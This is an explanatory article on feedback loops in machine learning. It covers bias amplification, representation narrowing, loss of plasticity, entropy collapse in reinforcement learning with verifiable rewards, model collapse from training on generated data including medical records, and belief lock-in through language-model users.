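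Suppose a set of photos shows women in medical clothing, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always chooses the likeliest label calls them all nurses. Once those labels enter the training data, nurses are even more overrepresented. A model that instead picks labels at random, choosing "nurse" two thirds of the time, keeps the proportions right but is less accurate. It labels only 56 percent of the women correctly, compared with 67 percent for the model that calls everyone a nurse.

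Taori and Hashimoto assume that each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model. If training adds a bias of at most δ beyond whatever is in the data, the total bias never exceeds

δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

If each round of retraining adds *m* human-labeled examples and *k* model-labeled ones, then in the long run a fraction *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the training data carries the model's bias. If that bias is B, the next model's is at most B × *k*/(*m* + *k*) + δ, where δ is the most bias that a round of training can add. B therefore stops growing by the time it reaches δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. This limit is 2δ if models supply half the new labels, 5δ if they supply 80 percent, and 100δ if they supply 99 percent. A steady supply of human labels limits the bias, but the limit may be too high to be useful.

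In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which models supplied 80 percent of the new labels, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. These classifiers always chose the most likely label, but Taori and Hashimoto explain that classifiers can behave much like random samplers when they fit their training data very closely. Accuracy improved over the same rounds because the data set was growing, so an engineer who watched only accuracy would have missed the small increase in bias.

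Another experiment used photos of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70 percent of the people were women. The first model labelled 90 percent of these people as women. After 16 rounds of retraining, that share rose to 95 percent when models supplied half of the new labels, and to 97 percent when they supplied 80 percent. In categories where most people were men, the models increasingly labelled everyone as a man. Most of the distortion in the mostly female categories came from ordinary training, which added 20 percentage points before any feedback. The feedback loop added another five to seven.

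Taori and Hashimoto also tested GPT-2, an early language model, with 80 percent of the new text coming from the model. They compared nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

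The beam-search result exceeded the predicted bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model, and later models could have added more bias. Training the model far longer, until it overfitted, reduced the final count to 0.8 but also made the model much worse at predicting new text and more likely to copy from its training data. These runs measured particular biases and did not test for model collapse.

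The theory also assumes that the model affects only the labels and not which photos people take. It therefore leaves out selective observation.

### Settling is not the same as narrowing

The news service in the first section settles on a fixed page whether or not it corrects its click counts for how often it showed each topic, but its data narrow only if it doesn't correct the counts.

A stable model can even exaggerate differences. In the coin example, the outcome rates for the two values of X would be 60 and 40 percent without the model's influence, but its predictions move them to 62.5 and 37.5 percent at the stable point. In the experiments by Veprikov and colleagues, the features of the records stayed as varied as before, so a model whose errors had disappeared could still give each record a different prediction.

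Narrowing can also happen in a loop that never settles. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, recommendations narrowed to five items while the user's interest in those items kept growing.

In practice, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), engineers stop retraining once the model changes by less than a chosen threshold. This check does not detect what has disappeared from the data, so a service that shows only sport would pass it after each nightly retraining.

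Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, found that stable models can also produce severe polarisation and much larger losses for some groups than for others. Common fairness methods sometimes helped, but they could also fail and prevent the loop from settling. In the sampling loop that Pagan and colleagues simulated, the less interested group shrank and then stayed small, which is what a stable but unequal outcome might look like.

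*Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026) applies similar mathematics to a language model that repeatedly revises its own draft. The paper assumes that each revision brings the draft closer to some fixed text, apart from a little random variation. If so, the changes should shrink quickly and level off at a small size. This happened in one series of revisions of an abstract, where each change was about 40 percent as large as the one before until the changes levelled off.

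Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a single series cannot confirm the assumption, because it shows only that the revisions slowed down. They suggest starting from several different drafts and measuring whether the drafts become more alike. If each draft settled into a different text, the process would have converged without removing the variety among the drafts.

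## How narrow data narrows a model's internal representation

The news service in the first section stores one number per topic, so its representation stays the same no matter how narrow its page becomes. Most modern models instead learn which features of their inputs to encode, and training rewards a distinction only if it improves predictions on the data the model receives.

A music service, for example, may learn to tell jazz for work from jazz for a party because listeners skip different songs in each setting. If it then plays only a few songs that do equally well in both, its log will contain no responses that depend on the setting, and telling the settings apart will no longer improve its predictions.

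### Which distinctions training keeps

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a formal account of how narrow data narrows a model's internal representation. A *task ecology* is the mix of prediction tasks a model faces. For a language model, each task is to predict the next word after a stretch of text. The representation groups together possible states of the world that the model treats alike.

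Merging two states does not reduce a model's accuracy if the next word has the same probabilities in both, in every context in the training data. Otherwise, even the best possible predictor loses accuracy, because it must use an average of the two states' probabilities. Dalla Riva proves that the extra loss equals the average Jensen–Shannon divergence of the merged states, which measures how far their probabilities lie from that average.

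This doesn't explain why a model would drop a distinction, since keeping a useless one costs nothing either. Dalla Riva therefore adds a pressure towards simplicity, β, which is a price on the information the representation carries. Splitting a group of states into two parts is then worthwhile only if

average divergence between the parts > β × h(λ)

where λ is the first part's share of the group and h(λ) = −λ log λ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ).

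In the simplest case, the two parts lead to entirely different next words in a fraction *q* of contexts and to identical ones in the rest. The average divergence is then *q* × h(λ), and the condition becomes *q* > β. If β is 0.01, the model keeps a distinction that matters in 3 percent of its data and drops one that matters in 0.5 percent. A feedback loop that reduced the share from 3 to 0.5 percent would make the model drop the distinction, even though the two kinds of situation were as common and as different in the world as before.

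Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training follows this rule. The theorems describe the best possible representation, and real training may not find it.

If a model with fixed weights treats two states alike under every prompt, no prompt can make it distinguish them. This is nearly true by definition, but it means that if a distinction is missing from the weights, longer prompts and step-by-step reasoning won't restore it, and the model needs more training. But a model that treats two states alike on typical text may still separate them in some unusual context, so a few failed prompts don't show that the distinction is gone.

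### Removing the brackets from a small model's data

Dalla Riva tested these ideas on very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One experiment used code in Lisp, a programming language that uses brackets to mark much of a program's structure. The models learned only to predict the next character, from code with some or all of its brackets missing. The test measured how much better the models predicted valid code than the same code with its brackets shuffled.

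| Share of training code with brackets | Advantage of valid over shuffled code |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.002 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.78 |

As expected, a model that never saw a bracket learned nothing about them, but 10 percent of the code gave almost three-fifths of the full effect. A modest amount of data may therefore be enough to preserve a distinction, at least one as regular as bracket matching. But Dalla Riva set the shares by hand and did not test whether a model that had already learned about brackets would forget them after they disappeared from its data.

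In a further experiment, training mixes that did better on the bracket test were more likely to be copied into the next generation of models. The average share of code with brackets rose from 47 to 89 percent over 25 generations. Testing for a distinction may therefore restore the data that support it, but developers have to know about the distinction first.

### Effective rank

Reinforcement learning creates a feedback loop by design, because an agent's actions determine which situations it learns from. To see whether the agent's representation narrows, researchers often examine the features its network computes for each situation. They put these in a matrix with one row per situation and one column per feature.

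The matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure its strength in independent directions. One common definition of *effective rank* first divides each singular value by their sum, which gives shares pᵢ, and then calculates

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

This equals the number of directions if all are equally strong, and approaches 1 if one direction dominates. The table shows four ways a game-playing agent might encode four rooms.

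| Encoding | Singular values | Effective rank | Rooms with different codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each room has its own feature, of size 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, but three of the features have size 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| One room has its own feature and three share another | 1.73, 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| A single feature takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5.48 | 1 | 4 |

A low effective rank doesn't prove that an encoding has lost distinctions. The second and third encodings have similar effective ranks, but only the third gives different rooms the same code. The fourth has the lowest possible rank and still gives every room a different code.

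The last layer of such a network usually computes a weighted sum of the features. With the fourth encoding, that sum can only rise or fall steadily from room 1 to room 4, so the agent can't learn that room 2 is best unless its earlier layers change.

### Networks that stop learning

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered that a network's *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning, declines. In 2022, Lyle and colleagues found that networks gradually became worse at fitting new targets, such as random labels. In the same year, Nikishin and colleagues identified a *primacy bias*, in which an agent overfits to its earliest experiences. Many agents train repeatedly on a store of past experience that fills gradually, so they use the earliest entries most. Excessive training over just 100 early steps harmed one agent for hundreds of thousands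 of later steps.

According to the survey, Lyle and colleagues later linked the loss of plasticity to three changes that do not always occur together: growing weights, collapsing feature rank and units that stop responding. Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that standard networks lost all plasticity within a few million training steps in continual learning, where a network faces one task after another.

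With loss of plasticity, unlike lock-in, a network may receive the correcting data and still fail to learn from them. Loss of plasticity can also occur without a feedback loop, such as when researchers choose the sequence of tasks. But the two problems can reinforce each other. An agent that has overfitted to its first experiences will act on them, and may then collect more of the same kind.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *AltNet* (2025) calls it unknown and uses an agent's performance as a stand-in for plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms from theory and proposes a remedy for one, the weakening of the signals that update the network. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) argues that agents can recover from rank collapse but not from value estimates that keep growing. If so, a low effective rank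 at one moment is weak evidence of permanent damage.

The best-known remedy for plasticity loss is to reset some or all of the network's weights periodically. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested resets and other remedies on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. The remedies made learning more robust on the two harder tasks and helped more as observations became noisier. But adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, made resets less effective at every level of observation noise. In the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates became unstable, a different problem from gradual plasticity loss.

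Other remedies can backfire. *AltNet* notes that penalties on large weights slow their growth but sometimes make rank collapse worse.

Even a successful reset only restores the network's ability to learn from the data it gets. If an agent has stored no data about a part of the world it avoids, a fresh network trained on the same data won't learn about that part either.

### Why a language model's answers become more alike

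Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve language models' reasoning. A model writes answers to problems in fields such as mathematics, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The model learns from its own answers, but the loop is not fully closed because the checker supplies outside information about each one.

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads probability over different outputs. *STARE* (2026) reports that entropy often collapses in methods that compare several answers to the same problem, leaving those answers nearly identical. Making the model choose its words more randomly only delays the collapse.

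A simple calculation shows how training can remove good answers as well as bad ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60 percent of the time and by method B 20 percent of the time, and makes a mistake the other 20 percent. Both methods always work. Each option has a score that determines its probability, and training adjusts these scores in small steps to increase the expected reward. The change in an option's score is proportional to

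its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

At first, this is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for method A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for method B. A gains more only because the model already uses it more.

| Accuracy | Method A | Method B | Mistake | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.37 |
| 90% | 72% | 18% | 10% | 1.12 |
| 99% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.21 |

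Losing method B does no harm on this problem, but it may on a problem that only B can solve. The loss cannot be inferred from the fall in entropy alone, because entropy would also have fallen, to 0.88 bits, if training had raised accuracy to 99 percent by removing mistakes and kept the two methods at a ratio of three to one.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes the same point about real training. It calls a collapse harmful only if the model concentrates on fewer kinds of correct solution and also either solves fewer problems when given many attempts at each or does worse on unfamiliar ones.

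### Does this training narrow what a model can solve?

Much of this dispute concerns *pass@k*, which *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines as whether a model solves a problem within *k* attempts. For example, on a test with one easy and one hard problem, a model might solve the easy one in 50 percent of attempts and the hard one in 1 percent before training. After training, it might solve the easy one in 95 percent of attempts and never solve the hard one. Its average pass@1 would rise from 25.5 to 47.5 percent, while its average pass@256 would fall from 96 to 50 percent.

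In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) summarises their finding: pass@1 rises, but the range of problems solved in many attempts can shrink. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the test on two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and also found that accuracy improved but pass@k at large *k* did not.

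*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes this limit to the model learning from its own answers. Without outside exploration, training mainly changes how often the model produces solutions it could already produce.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a counterexample. A model that handles images and text had to find paths through mazes. Before training, it failed on mazes of five or more steps, even with 512 attempts at each. Training extended the distance it could handle from two steps to about six, and it solved around 10 percent of mazes with two turns, on which the original model consistently failed. The paper concludes that the original model contained no valid solutions to such mazes. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that solves a maze once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 512 attempts about 95 percent of the time. But making such rare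 successes common is a large practical gain.

Both sides may be right about different problems in the same training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable. As training continued, the losses increasingly offset the gains. A fall in total pass@256 therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing new.

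The same paper also reports results from training only on problems with a given success rate. Training only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed raised pass@256 above the original model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates could produce progressively larger declines. This suggests that narrowing comes largely from continued practice on what a model already does well, which a system also tends to get when its data is selected based on its own successes.

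However, a drop in pass@256 may reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than lost ability, because the checker usually tests only the final answer and the model gets 256 attempts. Pass@256 also doesn't measure the representation. A model that has stopped using method B may still encode all the information needed to recognise when B is appropriate.

### Do larger models converge on one picture of the world?

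Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that training at scale has the opposite effect from narrowing. They propose that models trained on images or text are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that both come from. They expect this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

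Huh and colleagues compared pairs of models by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both representations and calculating the share they had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, although the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. If each item has ten neighbours among 1,000 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 can be far above chance even though most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak agreement.

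*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed the earlier claim that larger models form more similar representations. Larger models can look more alike by chance, because wider networks inflate many similarity measures and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers that might match. The researchers estimated these effects by shuffling which items belonged together, then corrected for them. The apparent convergence on overall structure largely disappeared, but different models still tended to place the same items near each other.

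*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the important difference is between local and overall structure. It compares the shortest networks of links that connect all the items and finds that more capable models agree more on these too, even after the correction. Agreement weakens when the distances must also match. This fits Dalla Riva's theory, which predicts that ideal models of the same data will agree on which states differ, but not on how far apart to place them.

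*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the agreement. *Umwelt* is a biological term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees see ultraviolet but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems develop similar representations when they have similar senses, data and goals, and that the models in these studies have a great deal in common because people took the photographs, named the objects and designed the networks. The remaining differences are also systematic. For example, image models rely on texture more than people do. Such differences are hard to explain as random errors on the way to a single best representation.

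The two hypotheses overlap. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, such as those of solid obstacles. Huh and colleagues accept that models with fundamentally different information can't converge fully, and that specialised systems may take shortcuts. Bees and people receive different information, so comparing them gives only weak evidence against Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. A better test would use models that receive the same information but serve very different purposes, and would include designs less modelled on humans.

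Huh and colleagues expect larger models to become more accurate only if their training data remain sufficiently diverse and detailed. This assumption is crucial for feedback loops, which can make the data less diverse and detailed. Huh and colleagues also expect a preference for simple solutions to drive convergence, and in Dalla Riva's theory the same preference removes weakly supported distinctions.

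### Separating useful convergence from lost distinctions

Agreement between models does not show whether they have lost any information. Dalla Riva proves that if two models reach the lowest possible loss on the same training data with the simplest possible representation, they merge the same states. Two recommenders trained on a log without science stories could therefore agree perfectly and miss the same distinctions.

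Disagreement between models can be informative. Dalla Riva trained small models on English, French and German and tested them on other texts. The models' errors and their disagreement with one another were both larger on Italian and Finnish, and larger still on the undeciphered Voynich manuscript.

A more direct test starts with cases that outside evidence shows to be different, such as two groups of listeners who answer a survey differently. Researchers can check whether the model's outputs differ between the groups. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the groups using only the model's features.

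| Do the outputs differ? | Can the probe separate the groups? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model kept the distinction |
| No | Yes | The model encodes the distinction but doesn't use it |
| No | No | The model merged the groups, or the probe is too simple |

The third result, merging the two groups, is a useful simplification if both want the same recommendations in every situation where people will use the service. It is a loss if treating them differently would serve them better, which only data from outside the log can show.

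Researchers could test whether the loop caused the loss by training two identical models on equally large logs, one selected by the model's own recommendations and the other by random ones. If only the first model merges the groups, the way its data were selected is the likely cause. They could then train that model and a new one on the outside data. If both learn to distinguish the groups, the first model lacked only the data, but if only the new one does, the first has also lost plasticity, the ability to learn from new data.

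## Language models that learn from text and users they have influenced

A recommender influences its training data through people's clicks, but the text a language model writes can enter its successors' training data directly, when people post it online and developers later collect it. People also adopt a model's opinions and phrases, which then appear in their writing and in the feedback they give to chatbots.

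Research on language models that learn from generated text mostly concerns model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines this as a degenerative process in which data generated by one generation of models pollute the next generation's training set. A model first loses information about rare cases (early collapse). Later, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety (late collapse).

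When language models are trained on the output of earlier models, three sources of error add up over the generations. A finite sample misses some rare cases. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Training may also fail to find the best version of the model.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Sampling error is enough to cause collapse. Suppose someone takes 100 measurements from a normal distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. They then draw 100 samples from the fitted distribution, fit another to those, and so on.

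The maximum-likelihood variance measures spread around the sample's own mean, which fits the sample better than the true mean does, so on average it is 1 percent too small. The expected variance shrinks by 1 percent each generation, and after 100 generations about 37 percent is left. Values more than three of the original standard deviations from the centre used to occur once in 370 draws. With the variance at 37 percent and the centre unmoved, they occur about once in 1.4 million.

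The centre also moves. After 100 generations, its expected squared distance from the original mean is 63 percent of the original variance, equal to the variance the model has lost. If many groups ran this loop separately and pooled their samples, the pool would on average be as varied as the original data, even though each group's line of models had narrowed. The 2025 paper *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* covers the more realistic case in which the lines are not separate, because developers unintentionally train on text from other companies' models.

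Correcting the 1 percent bias does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with unbiased estimates, the variance falls to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few runs. Changes in variance multiply, so a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original variance. In the example, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13 percent without it.

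A model that learns from generated text can lose rare words or diagnoses. If a disease accounts for one in 100 medical records, a set of 100 generated records omits it 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on a set that omits it cannot generate records of that disease again. If each new model learns only from the previous model's records, eventually only one diagnosis remains, and each diagnosis's chance of being that one equals its original share of the records.

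### A language model trained on its predecessors' text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia text. They produced each generation by further training the same pre-trained model on text generated by the previous one. They measured *perplexity* on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step. Training on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained only on generated text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. The increase was minor when each generation was also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data.

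Later generations of models produced more passages to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced.

Two features of the experiment affect the result in opposite directions. The models wrote with beam search, which amplified repetition much more than random sampling did in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. But each generated passage continued a passage from the original collection, so real text kept supplying some variety that a fully closed loop would lack.

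### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

The standard reply is that developers can keep their human-written data and add synthetic data to it, as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proposes. The bell-curve example shows how much difference this can make.

| Data for each new fit | Expected variance after 100 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last model | 37% | 0% |
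| 99 samples from the last model and 1 new real measurement | 68% | 66% |
| 90 samples from the last model and 10 new real measurements | 95% | 95% |
| The 100 original measurements and every sample since | 98% | 98% |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a Gaussian model inevitably collapses when generated data fully replace real data, and adds that even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. In the table, one real measurement in 100 keeps the variance from vanishing, though a third of it is still lost.

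Keeping the data from every generation works better, even though the original measurements also make up only 1 percent of the data after 100 generations. The early generated samples are close to the originals, and each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The *k*th fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100*k*²), and the product of these factors never falls below 98.4 percent. The share of real data alone therefore doesn't predict the outcome.

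But even when collapse is prevented, generated data is not as good as real data. After 100 generations, the accumulated set has 10,000 points, yet it estimates the true mean slightly less accurately than the 100 original measurements did. Its typical error is 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the originals and 0.01 for 10,000 real measurements.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model's error with the error from the same amount of natural data, and by that standard the accumulated set does badly. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several other definitions, including any increase in error compared with real data alone, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of content that the real data would never contain. In this example, accumulation prevents collapse if the term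 means a complete loss of variety, but not if it means any increase in error.

In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model of training to prove that a language model collapses if it learns only from generated data. For mixtures of real and generated data, they estimate how much generated data can be included without causing collapse.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show that a loop without real data can avoid collapse only if its samples keep getting larger. If the estimates are unbiased, the sample size must grow faster than in proportion to the number of generations. In the maximum-likelihood example, each fit loses a fraction 1/*n* of the expected variance, where *n* is the sample size. If the sizes are 100, 200, 300 and so on, the expected variance shrinks toward zero, but so slowly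 that 95 percent remains after 100 generations. The total loss never exceeds 1.6 percent if the sizes are 100, 400, 900 and so on.

By 2026, researchers largely agreed about the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) and others argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be weaker in realistic training. These positions are compatible, and the remaining dispute is over what future models' training data will look like.

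Human-written pages stay on the web when models write new ones, so accumulation describes the web better than replacement does. Old pages preserve the variety of past writing, but they contain nothing about events, slang or diseases that appear after models have come to write most new text. What a model learns about these depends on the mix of human and synthetic text available at the time. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* notes that much synthetic content online is indistinguishable from real data, so developers can't easily increase the human share of that mix.

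Companies also use models to generate training data on purpose, with tools such as NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). If they check this data against something outside the model, the check adds information that the bell-curve loop never receives.

### Medical reports that stop describing the patient

Rare cases may matter most in medicine. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a closed loop on several kinds of medical record. In the main experiments, each generation started again from the original pre-trained model and trained only on records that the previous generation had produced.

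With 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 222 in the fourth generated set. The models' perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample of generated radiology reports.

Counting distinct words does not always reveal that a model's output has narrowed. When a larger model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on 1,000 glaucoma records, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words. But much of the growth was irrelevant text, and terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent.

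In another experiment, a model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Each generation received the real images but learned from the previous generation's reports. After four generations, the share of unique reports had fallen from 96.2 to 0.9 percent. Once the reports no longer varied with the images, the images no longer helped the model predict them. In Dalla Riva's theory, a model under pressure to stay simple drops distinctions that do not help it predict. So real inputs are not enough to protect a model if the answers it learns from are generated.

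In a study by He and colleagues, the share of reports that gave false reassurance by stating "no acute findings" despite serious disease rose from 13 to 40 percent. The exact diagnostic figures need caution because some conflict. In one analysis, the model's detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82 to 30 percent. In another, it reported a collapsed lung in 95 percent of images while also classifying 95 percent as normal.

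Two physicians also edited 100 generated discharge summaries to make them clinically acceptable. The starting model, trained on real summaries, was already poor, and the physicians had to change 57 percent of its content. For the last two generations, they had to change about 88 percent. No doctors corrected the records between generations in these loops, and He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination in real hospitals may be more gradual.

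Mixing in real radiology reports greatly improved a GPT-2 model's ability to predict real reports but did not make its own reports more varied. After four generations of training on generated reports alone, the model's perplexity on real reports rose from about 5 to 212, and with five times as much generated text it reached 347. It was 8.2 when a quarter of the data was real and 6.2 when three quarters was. Yet with a quarter real data, the model's own reports used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 it used with none, so a model can apparently still predict varied text when its own output has very little variety.

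He and colleagues got 93 words from the same share of real data by selecting which reports went into the mixture. They kept generated reports that resembled real ones and favoured the most unusual real ones.

### Evidence that comes back as agreement

A feedback loop can form through a language model's users even if no one trains on text the model wrote. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to other people and then learns from the beliefs it has reinforced. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that certain beliefs become dominant and persistent across a whole population.

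Suppose people in a city visit flats to estimate the average rent. A user who has seen ten flats tells a language model what they cost, and the model includes this in its estimate. The user then asks the model for the average, gets an answer based partly on those ten flats, and treats it as separate evidence, which counts the same flats twice. If the user reports the new, more confident belief to the model, the model counts them again.

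Qiu and colleagues give each participant two beliefs. The *private* belief is the average of the participant's own measurements, and the *combined* belief also takes in what others report. Each belief has a certainty, which for a private belief is proportional to the number of measurements. In each round,

combined certainty = private certainty + sum of (trust × the other's last combined certainty)

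A *trust matrix* records how much weight each participant gives to every other participant's certainty. A trust of 1 means taking that certainty at face value, and a trust of 0 means ignoring it. The matrix below is for one model and two users.

| Who is listening | Trust in the model | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

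The users talk only to the model. With *N* participants, including the model, the outcome depends on whether (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1.

With 100 users and both trust values at 0.11, the model receives 100 × 0.11 = 11 times one user's certainty. Each user then takes 0.11 of that, which is 1.21 times what they put in. The echo therefore grows exponentially, by 21 percent every round trip, while real evidence grows by only one measurement per participant per round. By round 19, the model's combined belief is more certain than everyone's measurements together could justify, and by round 47 each user's belief is too.

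If both trust values are 0.09, the product is 0.81. Each echo is then weaker than the one before, and the combined beliefs converge to the truth. If the product is exactly 1, they still converge to the truth, but with too much confidence.

The proof in the appendix shows that above the threshold, the combined beliefs have no chance of settling on exactly the right value. The theorem as printed is about private averages, which converge to the truth however much people trust the model. But the proof tracks the error in the combined beliefs, so the theorem is evidently meant to describe those beliefs.

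This result is weaker than it sounds, because the group's final belief may be only slightly wrong. With 100 users and trust values of 0.11, the final error is typically only about 3 percent of the error in a single measurement, because the group has already pooled many measurements by the time its own beliefs, fed back to it, outweigh new ones. More trust makes the group stop learning sooner, with a larger error.

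The basic model leaves out more dangerous cases. If the early measurements share a bias, the feedback preserves the bias. If rents later rise, the new flats users visit barely affect their combined beliefs, although each user's own visits would eventually reveal the change. This is lock-in even in the narrower sense, where a system's data will not correct it, because the users have the correcting evidence but give it almost no weight.

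A hundred users need very little trust to cross the threshold, but millions of users would not necessarily make lock-in certain because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people discount each opinion more in a larger group. An extension of the theorem allows trust to differ between users and change slowly, as long as total trust stays above the threshold. The result also assumes that neither side ever corrects for the double counting. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire without human data, as forces that work against lock-in.

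### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in natural language, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, came from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the authority saw a person's belief and beliefs from the group, then gave its own. The person, who had been told that the authority was an expert and how much to trust it, then updated their belief.

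Another model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 200 rounds, the group converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. The result held in eight runs.

The instructions explain some of this. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs, so a view could die out much as the rare disease did in the generated records. People could not call the issue complex and had to take an unambiguous stance, which may be why the groups ended near the extremes. The simulation shows how a closed group can converge through a trusted intermediary, but nobody in it received new evidence, whereas real users can look things up. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should include new evidence.

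### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a third-party website. They used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged these in a tree of nested clusters. Two concepts count as similar if a small cluster contains both. They averaged over pairs of concepts to get a diversity score from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

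The researchers tested whether diversity fell over time, and whether its trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. They also checked whether the most active 1 percent of users became less diverse after more updates, allowing for time, language and other differences.

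| Test on the main measure | Change in diversity | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Down | p < 0.05 |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Up | p < 0.05 |
| Bend at the one GPT-4 switch tested | Down | p < 0.05 |
| Bends at two GPT-3.5 switches | Down | p < 0.05 for both |
| Most active users after each update | Down | p = 0.07 |

The rise in diversity among GPT-3.5 users is evidence against a general narrowing. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more purposes, or moved different kinds of work to different models. But they do not think a shift in work fully explains the gap on moral and political subjects. When they included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

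The other results also depend on the measure. At the later GPT-3.5 switch, one alternative measure rose slightly and two others showed no clear change. For the most active users, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

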